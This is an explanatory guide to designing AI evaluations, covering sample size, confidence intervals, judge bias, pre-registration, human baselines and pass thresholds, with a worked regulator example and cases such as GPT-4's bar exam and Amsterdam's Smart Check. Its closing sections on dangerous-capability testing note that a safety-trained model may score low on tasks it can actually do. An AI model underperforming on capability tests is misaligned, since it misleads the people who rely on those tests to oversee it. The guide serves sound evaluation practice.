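# How to design evaluations of AI systems: held-out sets, pre-registration and sample size

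## What an AI evaluation can show, and what must be decided before it

An AI evaluation tests how an AI system performs so that someone can make a decision about it. Companies use evaluations to compare versions of a product. Public bodies use them before adopting software, and government institutes test the most capable new models to learn whether they could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons. An evaluation usually consists of a set of questions, cases or tasks, called items, and a rule for scoring the responses. A set that researchers publish for general use is called a benchmark. The result is usually a percentage, and getting from that percentage to a decision takes a good deal of reasoning.

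In this invented example, a medicines regulator receives reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and its staff mark each one urgent or routine. A panel of experts sorted a sample of the same reports, and the staff agreed with the panel on 82% of them. This measured agreement is the baseline against which the regulator will judge any replacement. The regulator is now considering whether to let a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text, do the sorting.

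The reports that matter have not arrived yet, so the regulator can only run the model on past reports, compare each label with the reference answer (here the panel's label), and infer from the matches how the model would handle new ones. This makes the evaluation an experiment, as Miller argued in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items, so a score is only an estimate of how the model would perform on that population. Few developers of benchmarks have worked this way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

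*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that are together sufficient for a sound inference from old items to new ones. The test items must be independent of the model, which rules out items that were in its training data. They must be drawn independently from the same population of cases. And there must be enough of them. Weaker conditions sometimes suffice, but any of the three can fail in the regulator's office. The model may have been trained on old reports that the regulator published, two reports may concern the same patient, or the sample may be too small.

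### Chance and sample size

Suppose an analyst runs the model on 100 reports and it agrees with the panel on 86. On another 100 reports, it might have agreed on 83 or 90. The standard error is the typical distance between the score from one sample and the score that unlimited testing would give. For items that are either right or wrong, it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n is the number of items. Here that is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or about 3.5 percentage points.

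A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, here from 79% to 93%. If the analyst repeated the test many times with fresh reports and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. This interval contains 82%, so the model may be a little worse than the staff or a lot better, and 100 reports are too few to tell which.

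Suppose the regulator adopts a rule that the model counts as better than the staff only if the whole interval lies above 82% (treating the staff's figure as exact, for simplicity). A false positive occurs when the test finds a difference that does not exist, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that does. Both terms refer here to the result of the whole test, not to the label on a single report. With 100 reports, the model needs at least 89 matches to satisfy the rule. A model no better than the staff would do so by luck about 4% of the time. A model whose true agreement is 86% would do so only about 24% of the time. This 24% is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. With 1,000 reports, the power rises to about 94%.

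So a result of "no improvement found" from the small test would mean very little, since a better model would get the same result three times out of four. This matters most when finding nothing would be reassuring. If an evaluator uses a weak test to look for a dangerous ability and doesn't find it, they have learned almost nothing about whether the model has that ability.

### Accuracy on these items, and on all items of the kind

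A score of 86% can refer to two different kinds of accuracy. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential items similar to them.

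The difference affects the width of the interval. Language models usually respond with some randomness, so the same model may call a report urgent on one run and routine on the next. For benchmark accuracy, this randomness is the only source of chance variation, and the analyst can remove nearly all of it by running the same 100 reports repeatedly. For generalised accuracy, chance also affects which 100 reports are in the sample, and rerunning them does not reduce that variation. Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong items whose difficulty is spread evenly from very easy to very hard. Running each item twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half. Even unlimited repetition cannot remove more than two thirds of the variance, and reducing the rest requires new items.

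Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the same work, shows this for some pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. NIST also offers statistical models that estimate generalised accuracy more precisely. A deployment decision requires generalised accuracy, because the regulator will be sorting new reports rather than the 100 in the sample.

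The estimate applies only to reports similar to those tested, though. If all 100 came from hospital doctors, the analyst has estimated generalised accuracy for reports from hospital doctors. If patients start filing half the reports through a telephone app, the interval around 86% does not apply to their half.

### Errors that more data will not cure

Using more items reduces the error that comes from the choice of items. More items or repeated runs reduce the error that comes from randomness in the system's responses. More items also average out a scorer's random mistakes, but they don't reduce a consistent bias in the scoring.

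*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measures how large this effect can be when language models do the scoring, as they now often do. Messing had three different models judge 141 items from AILuminate, a test of whether models give unsafe responses. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the result, and disagreement between judges about particular items for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than half a percent. An ordinary standard error leaves out all of these sources of variance, and it was 53% to 70% too small in this test and a second one on political ideology. Adding items makes the confidence interval miss the true value more often, because the interval narrows around an estimate that still contains the judge's bias. Using three judges with three wordings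 each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. But three judges can share a mistake, and Messing says that only outside evidence, such as items with known answers, can show whether the judges are right.

A larger sample also doesn't fix a mismatch between the test and real use. The best-known example is ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount how Recht and colleagues built a second ImageNet in 2019, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Systems scored about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, though their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slight differences in how the two sets were assembled. An evaluator who takes whatever items are at hand should expect a larger gap, since even people trying to copy a test could not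 reproduce its population of items. The stable rankings are somewhat reassuring for a buyer who only wants the best of several models. They are less useful to the regulator, who wants to compare a model with people, because nothing in the ImageNet results suggests that a shift in the reports would worsen the performance of both equally.

The last source of error is the analyst. An analyst can raise the score without improving the model by trying ten versions of its instructions on the test reports and keeping the best result, or by looking at the model's failures and then excluding those reports as unclear. Neither requires dishonesty. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues of studies that used language models to label data. They found that a different choice of model or instructions led to wrong conclusions for 31% of the hypotheses, and that deliberately choosing the settings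 could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. Making these choices before the test protects against this error. A larger sample does not, because the analyst can still choose among the same options after seeing the results.

### Three kinds of validity

Researchers discuss most of these problems as problems of validity. A construct is the ability or property that an evaluator wants to measure, and Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the construct. The regulator wants to measure the ability to sort reports by urgency, and plain agreement with the panel is a doubtful measure of that. If most reports are routine, a model that marked every report routine would agree with the panel most of the time and miss every urgent case. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 78% of the benchmarks defined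 what they were meant to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% of the articles reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

A result has internal validity if it is correct for the setting of the test. This requires a large enough sample, fair scoring, and answers that had not leaked into the training data. External validity is the extent to which findings carry over to different populations, settings and times, a social-science definition that *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applies to AI. A measurement on hospital reports, for example, can be correct for those reports but may not carry over to other settings.

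These terms now have some official weight. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, cites the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires developers to show that their evaluations are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is reproducible if others get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The requirement binds only companies that have signed the code and whose general-purpose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk, so it would not cover the regulator's sorting test. The code does not list construct validity separately, but it does call for results that can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test, and an evaluation that measures the wrong thing is unlikely to produce them.

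### Two older practices

Most of the methods evaluators use to deal with these errors come from two sources. Machine learning supplied the shared test on unseen data. In the 1960s researchers promised machine vision and translation within a few years and did not deliver, and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of the work, needed a way to tell whether anything was improving. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the shared test to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who from the mid-1980s promoted the "common task framework" in speech recognition and translation. Everyone worked on the same problem with the same public data, and the sponsor scored the entries on data that the entrants had not seen. Splitting data into a part for building and a part for testing was already a long-standing practice.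 According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the new step was to reuse the same datasets as common benchmarks.

A held-out set is a group of test items that evaluators keep from a system and its developers until the final test. For example, NIST opened a programme in July 2026 that tests models on datasets their developers cannot access, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

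The practice of registering a study's plan in advance comes from medicine. In September 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would consider a clinical trial for publication only if its investigators had registered it before enrolling patients. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restated the policy. Registration publicly commits investigators to what they will measure, so they cannot pick the most flattering outcome afterwards. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 57% reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, all of which were registered.

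That is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. For example, fewer new heart drugs were winning approval. In cancer research, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found registered trials just as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug. A smaller finding by Kaplan and Irvin is harder to attribute to other causes. Twelve of their 25 registered trials showed a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome at the end, almost half of the trials could have reported success. AI evaluators have borrowed the practice of registration, which they call pre-registration.

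### What the regulator has to settle first

In its guide, the International Network asks evaluators to state, before they build or run a test, why they are testing, exactly what they mean to measure, and what they leave out. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, also aims to define in advance which results would count as crossing a threshold. It warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone, which do not resemble real use, and considers the science too young to certify a system as safe.

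Even a perfectly valid estimate does not determine what decision to make. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the rule that turns scores into action must also reflect the actual gains and losses, treat subgroups fairly and do no wider harm. For the regulator, marking a routine report urgent wastes an hour, but marking an urgent report routine may leave a dangerous drug on sale. The regulator must decide how many wasted hours to accept to avoid one missed warning, because no test result can settle that.

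The regulator therefore has to decide, before the model processes any test reports, which mistakes count and how heavily, which reports the test should represent, who supplies the reference answers, and how many reports are enough. It also has to decide which version of the model to test, with what instructions, and what will happen at each possible result. Some of these decisions require facts that the regulator does not have yet. The 82% is itself a score from a sample, so it has a standard error, and it comes from a panel whose members may disagree with one another.

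## Measuring the process the AI would replace or assist

The regulator cannot judge a model's 86% agreement with the panel until it knows how well its staff sort reports now. Organisations often skip this measurement because they assume that staff who have done the work for years must be accurate. If the regulator had assumed that its staff agreed with the panel 95% of the time, it would have rejected the model as a danger to patients. Its staff's measured agreement was 82%, so the model looks like an improvement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that a score of 10%, for example, may be strong or poor depending on how well people or other systems do, and that the baseline should itself be statistically robust.

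The 82% comes from 500 past reports, and the staff's marks matched the panel's on 410 of them. The panel marked 100 reports urgent, and the staff had caught 70 of those. The staff had also correctly marked 340 of the other 400 as routine. So the staff miss three urgent reports in ten, and they raise almost as many false alarms (60) as correct ones (70).

With 500 reports, the standard error of the staff's 82% is 1.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 85%. Suppose the model then agrees with the panel on 86% of 1,000 other reports. Both figures vary by chance, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.1²), or about 2.0 points. The interval for the model's lead therefore runs from roughly 0 to 8 points, which makes the lead borderline. Treating the staff's figure as exact would make the model look clearly ahead, because its own interval runs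 from 84% to 88%. Having the model sort the same reports as the staff usually narrows the interval for the lead.

### What to compare with

When an organisation is deciding whether to adopt an AI system, the natural baseline is what will happen if it does not. At the regulator, that is the present staff working with their usual backlog and interruptions. If the regulator compared the model with the best experts, it would be using a standard that its present process also fails, and it might reject a model that would have improved on that process. Experts are the right comparison when a developer claims that a model performs at expert level.

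A simple rule is a useful second baseline and takes little effort to test. Marking every report routine would be useless in practice, but it would match the panel on 400 of the 500 reports (80%), only two percentage points below the staff. A more sensible rule might mark a report urgent if it mentions a death or a hospital admission. If that rule did as well as the language model, the regulator could use it at almost no cost and explain every decision it produced. Where software already does the job, that software is the baseline, and the evaluator has to run it on the new items because its published scores come from other items and settings.

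The regulator also needs to measure time and cost, as well as accuracy. If urgent reports now wait three days for someone to read them, a slightly less accurate model that labels them within a minute may still protect patients better. So the regulator should record how long each report waits, how many minutes of work it takes and what that work costs. It should record the same things for the new process, including the time staff spend checking the model.

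### Which people: GPT-4 and the bar exam

"Human performance" can vary widely depending on which people are measured. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) kept the reported score of 298 out of 400 but compared it with different groups of test-takers.

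The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez found that the figure roughly matched a chart from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, for example, Illinois had 426 repeat takers and 284 first-timers. The median February candidate scored about 264, compared with 282 in July.

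| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test-takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates. Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and inferred its width partly from New York's pass rate. The abstract gives the percentile among those who passed as the 48th rather than the 45th. The fall from the 90th percentile to the 68th doesn't depend on these estimates, since it comes from two charts for the same exam.

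The right row depends on the question. A law firm considering whether to give work to a model should look at the last row, because people who passed the exam do that work now. Even in that row, GPT-4 and the candidates were tested under different conditions. Candidates sit the exam without books, while Martínez argues that GPT-4 was effectively taking an open-book exam because it had absorbed so much text in training. The grading of GPT-4's essays also departed from the official method.

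Percentiles can also exaggerate small differences in score. Martínez tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice section with two sets of instructions. It got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% with carefully tailored instructions and worked examples. That difference moved it from the 48th percentile to the 82nd among people who had passed, because so many of them scored in between. Anyone quoting a percentile should also give the raw scores of the AI and the people it is compared with.

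### The model alone, or the model with its reviewer

If a person will review the model's output, the regulator is choosing between staff working alone and staff working with the model. The model's own score does not measure how well staff perform in either case.

*Better Together?* (2025) shows that the case for automation can depend on which workers form the baseline. In a field experiment in child protection, some social workers saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding whether to investigate a family, and others did not. The researchers then examined whether the score should have decided more cases. Workers without the tool chose not to investigate some children with a score of 20, at the high end of the scale, and later harm among those children was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Compared with those workers, automation looks attractive because the algorithm would have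 sent these children for investigation. But when workers saw a high score and still decided against investigating, later harm among the children was close to the control group's average. Compared with the decisions of workers who had the tool, relying more on the score had no significant estimated benefit. The researchers based these estimates on the experiment's data and did not test automation itself.

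The way people review the model's output also affects how well the combined process works. If the regulator's staff check only the reports that the model marks urgent, they can remove false alarms, but they never see an urgent report that the model marked routine. The combined process can then catch no more urgent reports than the model alone, and it will catch fewer if the reviewers overrule some of the model's correct warnings. An evaluator who tested the model alone and assumed that human review could only make things safer would be wrong about missed urgent reports, which are the most important error.

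### Taking the measurement

A fair comparison gives people and the model the same items, the same information about each item and the same scoring. The International Network wants the same criteria and graders for every system under comparison, but allows prompts and settings to differ if the aim is to learn what each system can do. For a human baseline, it also makes sense to hide from the graders which answers came from people.

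A reliable baseline needs enough people as well as enough items. If two employees sort all 500 reports, the baseline is precise for those two but is weak evidence about the other staff. Outsiders paid a flat fee per answer have a reason to hurry, and less reason to be careful than employees whose mistakes may reach a patient. An evaluator who recruits outsiders therefore has to pay for accuracy, and should report how. Employees are also unlikely to behave as usual if they know their results may decide whether a machine takes over their work, so the evaluator should measure their performance before that possibility is announced.

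Published baselines rarely include enough detail to check any of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline. Of these, 47 gave a score, but only one stated a time limit and only one gave the screen resolution. Without the time limit, readers cannot tell whether people had ten seconds per image or ten minutes, and a model that outperformed people given ten seconds might well have lost to people given ten minutes.

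*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of models' chemical and biological capabilities, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline. This includes the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use and other testing conditions, and any differences from the model's test. Developers should also justify summarizing human performance with a figure that is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the model. Mismatched measures can distort the comparison. If five people vote on each answer and the developer compares their majority with a single response from the model, the humans gain an advantage that no individual has. Comparing the model's best of ten attempts with the average person favors the model instead.

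Sometimes a human baseline is impractical, for example because there are too few experts or the task would take each of them weeks. *STREAM* then asks developers to explain why and to give another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or experts' judgements obtained by a stated method. This seems right to me as a minimum for tests of dangerous capabilities, where a percentage with nothing to compare it to could be alarming or trivial.

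*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more care than most cities to measure its existing process, but its comparison still ended in dispute. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening (*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, Pulitzer Center, 2025). It computed a risk score from 15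 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city wanted it to flag fewer applications than the caseworkers did, with a larger share of those flagged containing real errors.

The city tested both the model and its caseworkers for bias. The first version of the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants and men more often than others, while the caseworkers more often wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women. The city would have missed the caseworkers' bias if it had assumed they were neutral.

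The finding also depended on how the city counted errors. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones. But among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch. The model was therefore unfair to non-Dutch applicants by the first measure and to Dutch applicants by the second. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data until most of the gap disappeared.

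In internal tests, the model was now 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model judged applications better than staff did. But both the training data and the trial gave reasons for doubt. The city had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, more than half of them labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. In a trial on recent applications, experts re-investigated only those that the model had flagged. By Lighthouse Reports' definitions, an unflagged application counted as a correct decision if caseworkers had also seen no need to investigate. For unflagged applications, caseworkers' decisions were therefore both the baseline and the reference answer, so the trial could not detect errors that caseworkers shared with the model.

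In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city was checking whether the model was free of bias and whether it detected problems better and more fairly than caseworkers. The journalists found that the model failed on both counts. It flagged more people than before and was no better at picking out the applications that deserved scrutiny. Its bias had also reversed, so that it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. But the city reported on its research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, that the model "appeared to perform better than the old method", with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

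The sources also disagree about whether the pilot had a baseline. The Pulitzer Center describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left no new human decisions to compare it with. The Algorithm Register entry may explain the discrepancy, since it describes employees checking applications after the model had flagged them. People who already know the model's answer do not provide an independent baseline. If that was the arrangement, the city could only compare the pilot with caseworkers' decisions on earlier applications, and neither "better" nor "no better" is well supported. Lighthouse Reports attributes the increase in flags to a cutoff score set too low, which the city could have raised, but the reversed bias has no such simple explanation.

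In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination with certainty. The council agreed the following April. One of the pilot's goals had been to reduce bias relative to the caseworkers, but the city ended it for failing to meet an absolute standard. By the city's own analysis the caseworkers would have failed that standard too, yet they took the screening back. Hans de Zwart, who advised the city and opposed the project, argued that nobody had shown the model to be useful enough to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. That is a reasonable argument for demanding more of the model, but the city could have decided before the pilot whether it required no discrimination or only less than before.

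### The regulator's own records

The medicines regulator's archive already contains the kind of baseline Amsterdam lacked. Staff labelled each of the 500 reports when it arrived, under their normal workload, with no model to consult or compete with. The records cover everyone who sorts reports, in proportion to how much of the sorting they do. The model can process the same reports.

Archived labels can still overstate how well the staff performed. Suppose supervisors later corrected 15 of the 30 urgent reports that staff had missed, and the database kept only the latest label. The staff would appear to have caught 85 urgent reports instead of 70, and their agreement with the panel would rise from 82% to 85%. If the model is to replace the first label, the regulator needs that label and its time stamp. The panel must also work without seeing the staff's decisions, since experts tend to accept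 a plausible label when they see one, which would inflate the staff's agreement with the panel.

Other measurement faults make the staff look worse than they are. An employee may have phoned the doctor who sent the report and learned that the patient had recovered. The model won't make such calls, so the baseline should include this advantage. But the panel needs the notes of the call, or it will count a well-informed decision as a mistake. It can also count correct decisions as mistakes if the regulator changed its definition of "urgent" last year and the panel applies the new one to old reports.

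The choice of reports can bias the measure of staff performance in either direction. Difficult reports may have no recorded label because staff passed them to a colleague for advice, and leaving them out makes the staff look better than they are. Sampling only reports that led to complaints makes them look worse. A random sample of all incoming reports avoids both biases if the evaluators trace the difficult ones to whoever decided them.

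The regulator could also ask some of its staff to sort a fresh batch without interruptions or a backlog. The result should not replace the 82%, because nobody works that way now. But if the staff reached 90% under those conditions, much of their error would come from the workload, and hiring two more people would become a serious alternative to the model.

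## Turning the deployment decision into thresholds

The regulator knows how well its staff sort reports, but it has not yet decided what the model would have to achieve to take over from them. No test can settle whether a model is "good enough", so the regulator has to replace that phrase with a claim that the results could contradict. To do so, it has to write down the decision, the primary outcome, the exact system under test, and the result that would change the decision.

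The regulator must decide whether the model should give every incoming report its first label, a job that staff now do. For the primary outcome, the measure on which the decision mainly rests, the regulator chooses the difference between how often the model agrees with the panel and how often staff do. The system being evaluated is one version of the model with one set of instructions, because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing its name, and a result for the March version may not hold for the June one.

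It is easy to be vague about which result would change the decision. If the head of the department intends to adopt the model whether it scores 70% or 90%, the regulator has little reason to pay for the test.

### Four claims and their pass rules

Most deployment tests support one of four claims. The first three pass rules below use the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the system and the baseline. The last uses a one-sided 95% upper bound, calculated to lie above the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the test.

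| Claim | Pass rule | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the baseline | The whole interval lies above zero | The new system costs more or brings new risks |
| Not worse by more than a margin (non-inferiority) | The lower end of the interval lies above minus the margin | The new system is cheaper or faster |
| Equivalent | The whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero | A change in either direction would cause trouble |
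| Failure rate below a ceiling | The upper bound lies below the ceiling | The failure is too serious to trade for other gains |

One result can satisfy one rule and fail another. With 86% agreement on 1,000 reports, the model led the staff by somewhere between roughly 0 and 8 points. This result is borderline evidence that the model is better and strong evidence that it is no more than 5 points worse. It does not establish equivalence within 5 points, because the model could be up to about 8 points better.

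People often claim equivalence when they have only failed to find a difference. If the model matched the panel on 41 of 50 reports, its score would equal the staff's 82%, but the confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 points worse to 11 points better.

Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, use several of these rules to audit AI research agents, which run experiments and propose results. The lower confidence bound on an agent's gain over the baseline must reach a minimum useful gain, not just zero. To check whether the agent needed its experiments, the auditors then give fresh agents the same starting material but no new measurements. The claim passes only if none of these agents matches the original result and the upper bound on their success rate is at most 5%. In each of two audits on real data, all 96 attempts failed, which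 put the upper bound (at 99% confidence) at 4.68%. If there had been only 80 attempts and all had failed, the bound would have been about 5.6%, and the claim would not have passed.

### Why the bound has to clear the threshold

Suppose the model agrees with the panel on 79% of 1,000 reports. That is 3 points below the staff's rate, and the regulator would tolerate a shortfall of 5. But the confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points worse to 1 point better, so the true shortfall could easily be more than 5.

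If a model's true agreement is exactly 5 points below the staff's, its measured shortfall will be smaller than 5 points about half the time, and a rule based only on the score would then pass it. If the lower end of the interval has to clear the margin, the model passes about 2.5% of the time. The same reasoning applies to a ceiling, such as a 1% failure rate. Two failures in 300 reports is a rate of 0.67%, but the one-sided upper bound is about 2.1%, so the model doesn't pass.

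Using the bound also gives suppliers a reason to want a larger test, because a small one is harder to pass. If only the score counted, the supplier of a poor model would prefer a small test, where luck matters more.

### Choosing the margin

A non-inferiority margin sets the worst performance that an organisation would knowingly accept, so the organisation should base it on the consequences of errors, not on the number of items available.

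The regulator's staff take about six minutes to sort a report, so handing the job to the model would free 50 hours for every 500 reports. Each false alarm wastes an hour, so the model could raise 50 more false alarms per 500 reports than the staff do, 110 instead of 60, before it used up the time it saved. In return, the regulator wants far fewer missed warnings, at most 5 per 500 reports instead of 30. A model at both limits would make 115 errors where the staff make 90. It would agree with the panel on 77% of reports, 5 points below the staff's rate, and the regulator adopts those 5 points as its margin.

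Under this calculation, a model can be acceptable even if it agrees with the panel less often than the staff do, because a missed warning is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose the regulator considers one missed warning as bad as 20 wasted hours. The staff's errors are then equivalent to 660 wasted hours per 500 reports (60 plus 30 × 20), and those of the model at the limit to 210. A model with 86% agreement could be worse than either, since 70 errors made up of 20 false alarms and 50 missed warnings would be equivalent to 1,020 wasted hours.

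So a margin on agreement cannot be the only threshold. In a large enough test, even a useless rule that marks every report routine would pass, because its agreement is only 2 points below the staff's. Designers of drug trials avoid this problem by setting the margin smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, so that a placebo cannot pass. That would be impractical here because the staff's advantage over the useless rule is so small.

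The regulator therefore adds a ceiling on serious misses, meaning urgent reports sorted as routine. It will adopt the model only if both of these hold:

- The model's agreement with the panel is at most 5 points below the staff's, judged by the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference.
- Serious misses make up less than 1% of all reports, judged by the one-sided 95% upper bound.

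Marking everything routine would produce serious misses in 20% of reports, so it fails. The staff would fail too, at 6%. Amsterdam ended its Smart Check pilot over an absolute standard that its caseworkers would also have failed. The regulator has a good reason to ask more of the model than of its staff, because it collects the reports to find clusters of reactions to one drug. Different employees tend to miss different reports, so they will usually catch some of the reports in a cluster. A model that fails to recognise a particular reaction may miss every report of it.

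Requiring both results makes it harder for a bad model to pass, but a good model can also fail either one by bad luck. The thresholds therefore determine how many reports the test needs.

### The inconclusive result

The model meets the first threshold if the whole interval for the difference lies above −5 points, and fails if the whole interval lies below −5. A model that agreed with the panel on 70% of 1,000 reports would fail, because its interval would run from about −16 to −8 points. If the interval contains −5, as it does for the model that scored 79%, the test has not established whether the shortfall is acceptable.

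If the plan has no rule for an inconclusive result, the model's supporters and opponents will each say that the other side has proved nothing, and the more senior side will probably win. The regulator decides in advance that after such a result the staff will keep sorting and it will run one more test on new reports, with the sample size fixed now. If the model does not pass that test, the regulator rejects this version. It allows only one retest because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A model exactly at the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing a single test, but about a 22% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

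It helps to record why a test was inconclusive, because the remedy depends on the reason. Ning and colleagues distinguish statistical uncertainty from an incomplete audit. A further stage of their two audits examined whether experimental feedback had helped the agent, and both results were inconclusive. One audit had all 60 control comparisons but too much statistical uncertainty, which calls for more data. The other was incomplete because the auditors could analyse only 59 of the 60. Withholding a verdict over one missing comparison is strict, but it removes the temptation to drop an awkward comparison and carry on.

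If a test of dangerous abilities leaves a developer unsure whether its model could help someone build a weapon, however, the developer should act as though the model could until it has better evidence.

### From dangerous capabilities to test scores

Companies that build the most capable models publish frontier safety frameworks, which name the capabilities a company considers dangerous and the safeguards it will adopt if a model reaches them. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, wrote *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for developers whose models are still some way behind the leaders. It shows how to turn a threshold stated in words into a number.

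One of the template's hazardous capabilities is enabling someone without technical expertise to develop, acquire or deploy a chemical or biological weapon. Developers can't test this directly, so they look for a prerequisite task. A model that can't do the task very likely lacks the capability too. One candidate is ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures on which a human expert scores 79%. A model that gets most of them wrong is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through real laboratory work, so a low score can count as evidence of safety. A model that gets them right may still be unable to do so, because making a weapon takes much more than answering questions, so the developer has to investigate further.

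METR asks developers to publish two kinds of figure. A hazardous capability indicator is the developer's best estimate of what a dangerous model would score. An early-warning threshold is a lower score, chosen so that the developer can be confident that any model below it is not dangerous. For example, a developer might estimate that a dangerous model would score 79%, expect that better instructions and tools could add 10 points before the next round of tests, and allow 4 points for chance. It should then set the early-warning threshold no higher than 65%, so that the warning comes before a model is dangerous.

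The gap also has to cover whatever the developer builds before it tests again. Under the template, that means any new model with less than four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested, and up to six months of other improvements. The gap needs to be wider if the developer scales up quickly or tests rarely.

Google's framework has similarly used "alert thresholds", set below what the company calls critical capability levels, as early warnings. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. The company responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

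### A low score needs a serious attempt at a high one

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that nobody tried hard enough to bring it out. Evaluators call this effort elicitation, and it includes writing better instructions, giving the model tools, letting it make several attempts, and training it further on the task. Elicitation can matter a good deal, as it did for GPT-4 on the bar exam.

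Under METR's standard, before a developer concludes that its model cannot do a task, it must make the kind of effort that a malicious person with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and code might make. That can include training the model to attempt harmful tasks, because a thief could do the same. If the developer tests only the version that it has trained to refuse dangerous requests, the model may score low because it refuses tasks it could do.

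The medicines regulator wants to know how the model performs with the instructions it will use, so it should not let the supplier report the best of ten attempts. A developer trying to rule out a danger should report something close to the best, even though that would usually be an unfair comparison, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Some of the model scores that METR cites for ProtocolQA are based on the most common answer among 32 attempts. For the same reason, that measure is easier to defend when ruling out a danger than when comparing a model with an individual expert.

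### When the model passes the tests

Tests of prerequisites provide evidence of safety only while models fail them. Once a model does well on all of them, the developer no longer has that evidence, but the results don't prove that the model is dangerous.

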